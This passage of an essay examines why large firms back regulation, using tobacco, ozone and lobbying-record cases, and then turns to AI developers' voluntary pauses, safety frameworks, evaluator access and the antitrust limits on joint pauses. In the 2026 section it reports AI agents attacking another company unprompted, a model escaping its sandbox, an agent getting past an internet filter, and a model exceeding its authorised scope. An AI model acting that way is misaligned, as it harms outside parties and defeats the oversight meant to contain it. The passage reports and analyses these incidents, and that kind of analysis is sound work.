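That argument leaves out the difference between the company's sales and the industry's. Suppose Americans buy 100 packs, 50 of them from Philip Morris. If a law cuts smoking by a tenth, to 90 packs, but raises the company's share to 57 per cent, Philip Morris sells slightly more than 51. Its share would have to rise above 55.6 per cent for its sales to grow, which is a lot to expect from advertising rules. But a company might accept slightly lower sales in return for protection against new competitors or a better reputation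 with juries.

It is hard to judge the Act's effects from Philip Morris's later market share or the number of smokers. If the company still sold about half of America's cigarettes years later, that would be consistent with its rivals' prediction, but also with the law having no effect on competition, because the company already sold half of them. Americans had been giving up smoking for decades before 2009, so a continued decline would not show that the Act had worked. The decline would have to speed up in a way that taxes, local smoking bans and e-cigarettes could not explain.

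### When the backer's profit and the public's benefit coincide

| | Who pressed for it | Who opposed it | Who bore more of the cost | Whether the harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Act, 1833 | Workers and reformers; Marvel says leading manufacturers too | Advocates of the factory owners, such as Ure | Probably water mills, and families that lost wages | Yes, but rising incomes and machinery explain part of it |
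| Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | Reformers and Roosevelt; the big packers once taxpayers were to pay | The big packers at first; small packers protested against the rules | Small packers, taxpayers and people who bought meat | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Environmental groups and the EPA; DuPont from 1986 | DuPont until 1986; European producers resisted deep cuts | Small CFC producers, and customers who paid more for substitutes | Yes, substantially |
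| Tobacco Control Act, 2009 | Health groups and Philip Morris | Reynolds and Lorillard | Smaller brands, according to rivals and critics | Uncertain, because smoking was already falling |

Unlike the potters, who started their own campaign, the large firms in these cases mostly joined campaigns that other people had begun. The firms had more influence on the content of a law than on whether it passed.

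A law can serve the firms that back it and still reduce the harm. The Montreal Protocol is the best example, because DuPont expected to profit by selling substitutes as CFCs disappeared, and the ozone layer has begun to heal. The Tobacco Control Act is the weakest example, because Philip Morris had an obvious commercial reason to support it but the Act's own effect on smoking is hard to find. Philip Morris still made its money from cigarettes, and its surest way to gain from the law was to increase its share of the cigarette market.

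## Lobbying records: which firms support stricter rules

Steam mills, meatpackers, DuPont and Philip Morris are well-known cases partly because critics singled them out. Lobbying records cover thousands of companies that nobody selected for their motives, so they can help show whether large firms support stricter rules usually or only in a few famous cases.

Under the American Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists must report who their client is, how much the client spent and which issues they raised. Most filings don't make clear whether the client supported or opposed anything.

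### Reading a position from a filing

Some filings are easy to interpret, such as one that reads "Worked in support of GMO labeling legislation". Others are misleading. One company reported supporting a Senate resolution, but the resolution disapproved of an EPA finding on greenhouse gases, so the company was lobbying against regulation. Another listed a resolution "expressing the opposition of the Congress" to an EPA rule. Those words come from the resolution's title, and the filing doesn't give the company's own view.

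Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, began with nearly 2.3 million lobbying filings from 1999 to 2020. They kept the 127,850 that mentioned one of twelve kinds of regulation, such as environmental or labour law, and whose client appeared in a database of listed companies' accounts. They then read 3,086 filings on eight topics, all containing words like "support" or "oppose". Although these filings were chosen for their clear language, 41 per cent did not show the client's position. In 79 per cent of the 1,821 that did, the client favoured stricter rules or opposed weakening existing ones.

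The two economists trained two computer programs on 70 per cent of the hand-coded filings to identify a filing's position from its words, then tested them on the rest. One program classified 81 per cent of the test filings correctly and the other 86 per cent. When applied to all 127,850 filings, each program found a position in about a quarter of them, and about 97 per cent of those positions favoured stricter rules.

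The rise from 79 to 97 per cent may mean that companies were more favourable in the filings that nobody read, most of which were presumably on other topics or less explicitly worded. It may also mean that the programs mistook opposition for support. An overall accuracy figure cannot rule this out, because a program that labelled all 1,821 clear filings as support would be right 79 per cent of the time and miss every case of opposition. The real programs had a harder task, since they also had to recognise filings with no clear position. Mistakes unrelated to company size would make the link between size and support look weaker than it is. But if the programs misread large companies' filings differently from small ones', they could exaggerate the link or create a false one.

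In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) published a new version based on more than 20,000 filings. In an article about the research, they report that the classification is 86 to 87 per cent accurate, so it gets about one filing in seven wrong. They also checked a separate sample by hand and found no evidence of systematic bias.

### How much size matters

The study's model builds on the argument that a fixed compliance cost can force small firms to close and leave large ones better off. A rule that raises every firm's cost per unit in the same proportion leaves profits unchanged. In the simplest version, where every firm pays the same fixed cost, the firms that gain are exactly those with above-average sales. A few very large firms can raise the average far above what most firms sell, so in many industries most firms would lose.

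According to Macedoni and Weinberger, a company at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The pattern also appears when they measure size by employment or market share.

The 2024 version found a much smaller difference. It compared companies in the same broad sector and year, controlled for the topic of the filing, and excluded any company that had argued both ways on a topic in the same year. It estimated that a company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules, and one of the two programs' results was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Market share had a clearer effect. An extra 10 percentage points of share was associated with a rise in support of 1.6 or 2.4 points, depending on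 the program.

Part of the gap between 0.3 and 12 probably comes from holding capital constant. Companies with more factories and equipment are less likely to support regulation, and companies with large sales tend to have more of both. A comparison of sales alone therefore mixes two opposing effects. The 12-point figure separates them, but it compares companies with very different sales and the same capital. Such pairs are unusual, so the difference between a typical large company and a typical smaller one is probably less than 12 points.

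Capital is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 97 per cent of all positions are supportive, a 12-point gap between larger and smaller companies is hardly possible. The newer classification presumably found more opposition than the old one, so the size of the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers read the filings. Larger companies are more supportive in both versions, and that finding is more reliable than any particular figure.

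"Smaller" is relative here, because the companies in the 2024 data had average annual sales of $19 billion, and all were listed companies that lobbied. The small potteries and slaughterhouses of earlier sections would not have appeared in the database. The filings can show that very large companies are more supportive than large ones, but they include few of the firms that a fixed cost would be most likely to close.

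The data also omit positions that companies express through trade associations. Earlier research cited by Macedoni and Weinberger found that firms in highly competitive industries tend to lobby through an association, while firms in concentrated industries more often lobby alone. The data therefore probably under-represent competitive industries.

### Concentrated industries and heavy equipment

If large companies support stricter rules to drive out competitors, their support should be strongest where they gain most from a competitor's exit. The 2024 version tests this with an index of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares in an industry. Twenty firms of equal size give an index of 0.05, and four give 0.25. By its estimates, a company with ten times the sales of another is 0.7 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules where the index is 0.05, and 4.4 points more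 likely where it is 0.25.

Size matters more in industries that already have many regulations, and less for companies whose products closely resemble their competitors'. It also matters less for companies that operate at several stages of a supply chain. A rule that burdens such a company's rivals may also raise the price of its supplies or hurt its customers.

In the newer research, the link between size and support is strongest in concentrated industries such as drinks, tobacco and clothing manufacture, and in industries where compliance costs are mostly fixed, such as pharmaceuticals and toys. This seems inconsistent with the 2024 version, in which the link came from the information and trade sectors and not from manufacturing. The effect could be weak across manufacturing on average but strong in a few of its industries. Even so, the difference is another reason not to rely too heavily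 on the details.

Companies with a lot of physical capital or a lot of debt tend to oppose stricter rules. Macedoni and Weinberger give the example of a chemical plant with billions invested in specialised equipment, which may have to be rebuilt when the rules change. A technology company whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more easily. The larger potters of 1863 objected to machinery on similar grounds.

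The details support this explanation. Physical capital reduces a company's support for regulation less when other industries could use the same equipment, or when the company sells many kinds of product. Companies with more intangible capital, such as patents and software, are more likely to support stricter rules. So a large company does not always gain from a rule that hurts its rivals, because the rule may also make its own factories obsolete.

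### Other reasons a large company might agree

Macedoni and Weinberger tested three other explanations for large companies' support for regulation. These companies might support a rule to influence its details, as Philip Morris was well placed to do. They might also want to advertise the quality of their products or protect their reputation. The researchers used data on lobbying expenditure, research spending, and ratings of environmental and social conduct. Each factor was sometimes associated with more support for regulation, but the link between company size and support was just as strong after they controlled for all three.

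This makes the alternatives less likely to explain the whole pattern, but the measures are rough. A rating of past conduct does not measure how much a company would lose if a scandal hit its industry. A company with 50% of an industry's sales would lose far more from a general collapse of trust than a company with 1%, even if both have the same rating. The larger company may want a law for that reason, even if it doesn't expect any rival to close.

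The result for concentrated industries is ambiguous in the same way. In an industry with four firms, each firm gets a large share of the benefit when a competitor leaves, but also when the public regains trust in the product. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, face high fixed compliance costs and also depend on patients believing that medicines are safe. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to compare rules within one industry. Large companies that want to burden small ones should prefer rules with high fixed costs to equally effective rules with per-unit costs, while companies that mainly want to restore trust should have less reason to care which type is adopted.

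There is some evidence that regulation drives small firms out of business, which would benefit large companies. Macedoni and Weinberger report that more businesses close in industries where regulation increases, and that small firms account for all of the rise. They accept that this does not prove that regulation caused the closures. Even if it did, a large company that foresaw the benefit might have supported the rule anyway.

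### Cleaner firms and dirtier rivals

A company of any size can also gain from a rule if it pollutes less than its rivals. Kennard applies this argument to climate policy in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020). Limits on carbon emissions raise costs for the whole market but shift sales towards the firms that can adapt most cheaply, so those firms may lobby for the limits.

The mathematical supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy* models two firms that sell the same product. Each chooses how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. A stricter rule adds a different amount to each firm's cost per unit. In this model, a firm gains from the rule only if its own added cost is less than half of its rival's.

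Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing before the rule. Each firm then makes 4 units and earns 16. The table shows what happens under two rules that each add 5 per unit to the dirtier firm's costs.

| | No rule | Cleaner firm pays 1 a unit, dirtier firm 5 | Cleaner firm pays 4 a unit, dirtier firm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner firm's profit | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| Dirtier firm's profit | 16 | 1 | 4 |
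| Price | 4 | 6 | 7 |

A firm that is only slightly cleaner than its rival loses money under the rule, because it cannot win enough customers to make up for its own higher costs. Under the model's assumptions, if such a firm still asks for the rule, it must have a reason other than gaining at its rival's expense. In the model, a charge on each unit of pollution can also hurt a rival, as a fixed cost can, if one firm pollutes much more per unit of output than the other.

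It may not matter for the climate that the cleaner firm profits. A rule that moves sales from a dirty producer to a clean one cuts emissions, and the clean producer supports it because it gains those sales. When a rule instead imposes a fixed cost that closes small firms, pollution falls only if the surviving firms are cleaner or total output drops.

### ExxonMobil and methane

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. In its 2022 report on climate lobbying, the oil company ExxonMobil advertised its support for methane regulation, including a rule the EPA had proposed. The company described its direct lobbying as consistent with keeping global warming well below 2 degrees, and said it backed policies that encourage emission cuts while providing energy security. Macedoni and Weinberger suggest that ExxonMobil may also support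 regulation because it stands to gain if smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

That suspicion is reasonable if much of the expense comes from inspecting wells, and each inspection costs the same however much gas the well produces. But the burden then depends on how much each well produces, not on the size of the company. A large company with thousands of nearly exhausted wells would also pay heavily, so a critic would need to show that ExxonMobil's wells were more productive than its competitors'.

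ExxonMobil could also gain from the rule even if no competitor closed. Buyers who choose gas because it is cleaner than coal may change their minds if they learn that the industry leaks a lot of methane, and they cannot easily tell one company's gas from another's. A company that had already reduced its own leaks would then want a rule that made the others do the same. Saving gas would be a weaker reason to want a law, because a company can repair its own leaks and sell the gas it saves without one.

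Macedoni and Weinberger found that ExxonMobil lobbied for stricter rules in every filing where they could determine its position. Yet *Pricing Corporate Climate Lobbying*, an article from the corporate governance institute ECGI, describes an undercover video in which a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist revealed efforts to undermine American climate legislation. At the time, the company was publicly affirming its commitment to the Paris Agreement.

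ExxonMobil may have supported the methane rule and fought the climate legislation, since a company can want one rule and not another. But a lobbyist who opposes a popular bill can list only its number, without stating a position, and a researcher will record the company's position as unknown. The positions stated in lobbying records may therefore be more favourable to regulation than the actual lobbying.

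If large, well-known companies are more careful than smaller ones to keep opposition off the lobbying form, some of the link between size and support reflects what companies choose to disclose. The 2024 version reports that companies whose positions could be determined from their forms tend to be smaller than the rest. Macedoni and Weinberger find this reassuring because large companies are not over-represented among the known positions. But the same pattern would appear if large companies more often left their opposition unstated.

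## What AI developers have done without a law

Companies that sold AI were asking for a law to restrain careless competitors several years before ChatGPT. In December 2018 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in a blog post that facial recognition could start a "commercial race to the bottom", in which companies would have to choose between social responsibility and market success. He wanted legislation to set a minimum standard for every company.

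In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies declined to supply facial recognition to police, though no law required them to. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its system for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law governing it. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia kept selling, so police could still buy the software.

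Facial recognition was a tiny part of IBM's, Amazon's and Microsoft's business, so they could give up those sales as CVS gave up tobacco. Clearview sold little besides facial recognition. Some frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) are closer to Clearview's position. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have no large unrelated business to support them while they hold back.

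### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish policies on the safeguards a model needs before they train it further or release it. Some of these policies make the company's restraint depend on what its competitors do.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". If safeguards could be scored out of ten, and OpenAI's scored eight and a rival's scored two, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to three. If every developer had the same clause, none could be the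 first to lower its safeguards, so the danger comes from a competitor that has made no such promise.

In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Anthropic had gone further than either company by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

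Anthropic explained its reasons at more length that June, in an essay on AI systems that build their own successors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the main passages. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. But, like a player in an assurance game, it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

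The argument assumes that the company holding back is more careful than the one that overtakes it. Felstead points out that every lab may believe it is the most careful and so conclude that it should keep going, but at most one lab can be right about this.

Other critics reject the condition altogether. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. He made this point about a later Anthropic proposal in a December 2026 post, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026). Anthropic would presumably reply that stopping alone delays nothing if a rival is only weeks behind. Häggström's principle is therefore most persuasive if the leader is well ahead, or if its example would lead others to stop.

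Developers' record on earlier promises is uneven. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 50 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The scores are based on what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would also score zero. Still, a rival deciding whether to trust these promises would have had the same public information.

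### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back in 2026 while their competitors were free to continue. Most of the triggers, lengths and costs in the table come from the companies' own accounts.

| | Trigger | After an incident? | Length | What the company gave up | What rivals released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | No | Open-ended | Sales to the general public | Meta's Muse Spark |
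| OpenAI pauses part of its training (August) | Its AI agents attacked another company | Yes | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Training time for its newest models | SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | An agent got round limits on internet access | Yes | Until OpenAI was confident in extra safeguards | Training, evaluation and some internal use | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
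| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | After failed tests, and soon after incidents with other models | Open-ended | A public launch planned for October | Gemini 4 Argon, as above |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | A higher standard of security and alignment | No | At least six weeks | An earlier start, and staff time | Delay still running in early December |
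| Anthropic adopts a waiting period (November) | Concern about AI that speeds up AI research | No | 14 days for each new frontier model | Use of the new model to improve later ones | Applies to future models |

The first case differs from most of the others because Anthropic had already finished the model, Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations instead of the public. Meta released Muse Spark in the same month (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark*, 2026). A developer that limits a release loses sales but can still use the model for its own research. A competitor worried about falling behind would therefore see little sign that the developer had slowed down. The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, unless the failed tests also stopped OpenAI from using it internally.

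OpenAI's August pause affected training itself. In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a narrower pause, covering one kind of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026).

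The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with outside tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about GPT-6.1 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

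Anthropic also made smaller cuts in the summer. It stopped external tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* calls this record ambiguous. It adds that frontier development continued, with Anthropic and OpenAI both releasing new flagship models in September, and criticizes the companies then calling for a slowdown for not naming any forthcoming model they would delay.

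Anthropic did so ten weeks later. On 30 November its chief executive announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Customers could still use all of the company's current models (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

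### After an incident, or before one

A company that pauses after its agents attack somebody may be protecting itself rather than making a sacrifice for the public. It has to find out what went wrong, and it may face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers if the same thing happens again. This corresponds to the column in the two-firm example where a risky firm brings a large loss on itself. OpenAI's two training pauses show that a frontier developer will stop some work when its own systems alarm it. They are weaker evidence that a developer would stop over dangers that have not yet caused an incident, or that would mainly harm other people.

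Anthropic's delay is more useful evidence here. The company said it was not responding to a safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It wanted time to protect its model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

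Part of this work also protects Anthropic's business. The company built restricted computing clusters to make its weights and research secrets harder to steal, and reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. A thief who copied the weights could destroy much of the company's lead, so even a developer that cared only about profit might spend six weeks preventing that. Anthropic said the number of flaws was typical of AI-assisted searches across the industry, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

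Outsiders also did not know the original schedule. Anthropic lost at least six weeks to the delay if it could have started in November, but less if the data or the computers would have been late anyway. Evaluators working inside the company could check this, but they would need to see its training plans.

### How much a few weeks cost

Mathur reports from the same announcement that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a developer's three-month lead over its nearest rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese developer.

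The loss from a delay can also be measured by the pace of progress. METR has found that the length of software tasks an AI system can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. A developer that stopped improving entirely for six weeks would miss a rise of about 27 per cent in that length, and one that stopped for 14 days would miss about 8 per cent. Anthropic's real loss should be smaller, because neither of its measures is a complete stop and its staff can still improve existing models and prepare for the next one during the delay.

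The waiting period is an even lighter restriction. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. It can keep using the previous model for that research, and it can use the new one for safety and security work immediately. Anthropic therefore gives up the extra help the new model would have provided over the old one during those two weeks. That extra help may be small today, but it would grow if new models came to do most of the research themselves.

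The 14 days are also much shorter than the legal waiting period Anthropic's chief executive suggested, which was perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with. The company has adopted about a sixth to a quarter of what it thinks is needed. Häggström takes this gap as proof that Anthropic will not do alone what it considers necessary. He assumes, generously in his view, that six more generations of models remain before people lose control, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total. The six generations are only an illustration, and the gap doesn't depend on them. A company would behave this way if it feared being overtaken, or if it wanted credit for caution without giving up much.

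Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. Gaining one year would take 26 waits of 14 days, or nearly nine delays of six weeks, even if every wait delayed progress by its full length and rivals did not carry on in the meantime.

So far there is little sign that customers or investors have punished these companies. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro service because demand for its new GPT-6 Astra model was straining its computers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes the result as a double pause. A company with more customers than it can serve loses few sales at first by training less, and might even free some computers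 to serve those customers. It loses sales later if a competitor's next model is better.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of its announcement, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who cites Reuters. The rise counts against the fear that a company looks weak if it holds back alone, which is similar to the fear of Schelling's hockey players. But one morning's trading is limited evidence, and investors may have been reacting to the legislative proposals in the announcement, which they may have thought would suit Anthropic if they became law.

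Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in a statement published on the same day as Anthropic's, said its September pause did real harm to its competitive position. OpenAI did not quantify the harm. It added that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would keep more cautious labs from falling behind. OpenAI had also put off selling its shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. That delay may have been a larger sacrifice than the pause, although a company with its recent record might have had trouble selling the shares.

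Another voluntary step on Anthropic's list could prove expensive. The company stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, had improved. Parekh notes that Amodei called the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can drop them if they hurt the company too much, which makes them easier to adopt but gives rivals less reason to rely on them.

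### Pulling rivals up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced these steps, Amodei (2026) also argues that one careful company can change the others. He describes a race to the top that works mainly through recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

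Skilled researchers are scarce, so this is a plausible reward for care. But the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive who benefits from the story. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention its safety practices whatever their real reasons, and rivals would then overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits. Rivals would still raise their standards for as long as they believed this.

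Amodei accepts that staying in the lead, which gives a company more influence over its rivals' standards, also makes the whole field move faster. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz asks how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. The promise depends on Anthropic judging itself under the commercial pressure that Amodei describes.

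The clearest case of one company copying another came in September 2026 and took only days. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own staff, and called on governments to require this of its competitors too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. This is how a race to the top should begin, but giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than stopping work, and the details took longer to settle.

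### Evaluators inside the company

Fudenberg and Koh suggested outside evaluators as a way for rivals to notice cheating sooner. In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR would see more than the public does and publish its conclusions.

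CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material.

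Other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is at the third of Anthropic's three planned levels of access. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started there by reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redaction.

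Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. CNA cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had since become more open. The dispute is hard to avoid because the facts that show how fast a company is moving are among those its competitors would most like to know.

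Mowshowitz praised the original commitment but thinks the labs have not given the full employee-like access they promised. The evaluators may also lack independence, because the companies choose them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said in the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that companies would still control the arrangement until the commitments were firm and public.

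Security specialists reacted differently to Anthropic's decision to give six independent evaluators employee-level access. Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside banks, but Krell objects that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of practice behind them. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and said it was rare for a company to allow it voluntarily.

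Krell's objection matters less for some jobs than for others. Six people could probably confirm that a large training run had not started before January, because such a run occupies many computers for weeks. They would find it much harder to confirm that nobody had used a new model for capability research during its first 14 days, since that could mean reading the records of thousands of small tasks.

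Criticism from other nuclear operators achieved little at Peach Bottom until a federal commission closed the plant. METR has no comparable regulator to back up its criticism. If it finds that a developer has broken a promise, it can publish the finding, but the developer decides how to respond.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and use, especially for skills in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons, and make sure they did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an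 independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess them, and a board committee would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

The accord brought in companies that had made no such promise two weeks earlier. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies", though they accepted that it might make sense to turn them into law later. Most of the leading American developers signed, so no signatory needs to fear that its main domestic competitors have promised less.

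But the companies may do less than they promised. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing, although the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. One company can therefore hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one without either breaking its word. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites the president's description of the approach as corporate "self-policing". The approach relies on each company's good faith almost as much as Responsible Care did in its early years.

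None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, so a developer could meet every term of the accord and still race its competitors. The accord covers how carefully companies develop models, and limiting their pace would require a different kind of commitment.

### Whether a joint pause would be legal

If each developer will slow down only when the others do, they could agree to slow down together, but American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest examples. If two developers agreed to release nothing new for six months, the pause may be what safety requires, but it would also benefit them as a cartel would. Customers would keep paying for the existing models, and neither developer would have to fear losing them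 to something better.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Felstead, a researcher on competition law, thinks a formal agreement to pause risks being condemned this way. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

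How developers design a pause affects the risk. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes the best-known scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. They all investigate the danger and take precautions, then resume work once the models meet a safety threshold.

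In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, since Section 1 applies only to agreements. A signed agreement between the developers carries the most risk. In a middle version, each developer could contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend than a signed agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

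A promise to stop, a duty to notify the others, checks on compliance and a penalty for cheating would help make a pause among developers work, just as they would help sustain restraint in the repeated two-firm game. But in court, each would be evidence of an unlawful agreement. A company that lost might have to pay three times the damage it had caused, and customers and state governments could sue even if federal officials chose not to. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against joining a pause that a court would eventually have allowed.

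The leading developers do not quite agree on how much competition law matters here. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, although he had told his staff that it might be hard to agree with competitors on a voluntary pause. Both can be right, because the law leaves each company free to slow down by itself. Companies announced every pause and delay in the table individually, which worries competition lawyers least.

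Smaller competitors have reason to like antitrust law as it is. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would be setting the standards and the speed limit for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere has an interest too, because it would be bound by limits its larger rivals had chosen, or would at least have to compete under them. The objection is still sound, since a joint pause could keep the current leaders ahead.

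Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He suggests that the federal competition agencies, which had opened an inquiry into their guidance on agreements between competitors, should explain when they would accept a pause for safety. A statute that ordered developers to stop at a given threshold would remove most of the antitrust risk, because they would be stopping to comply with the law rather than under an agreement with each other.

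### Can a developer hold back alone?

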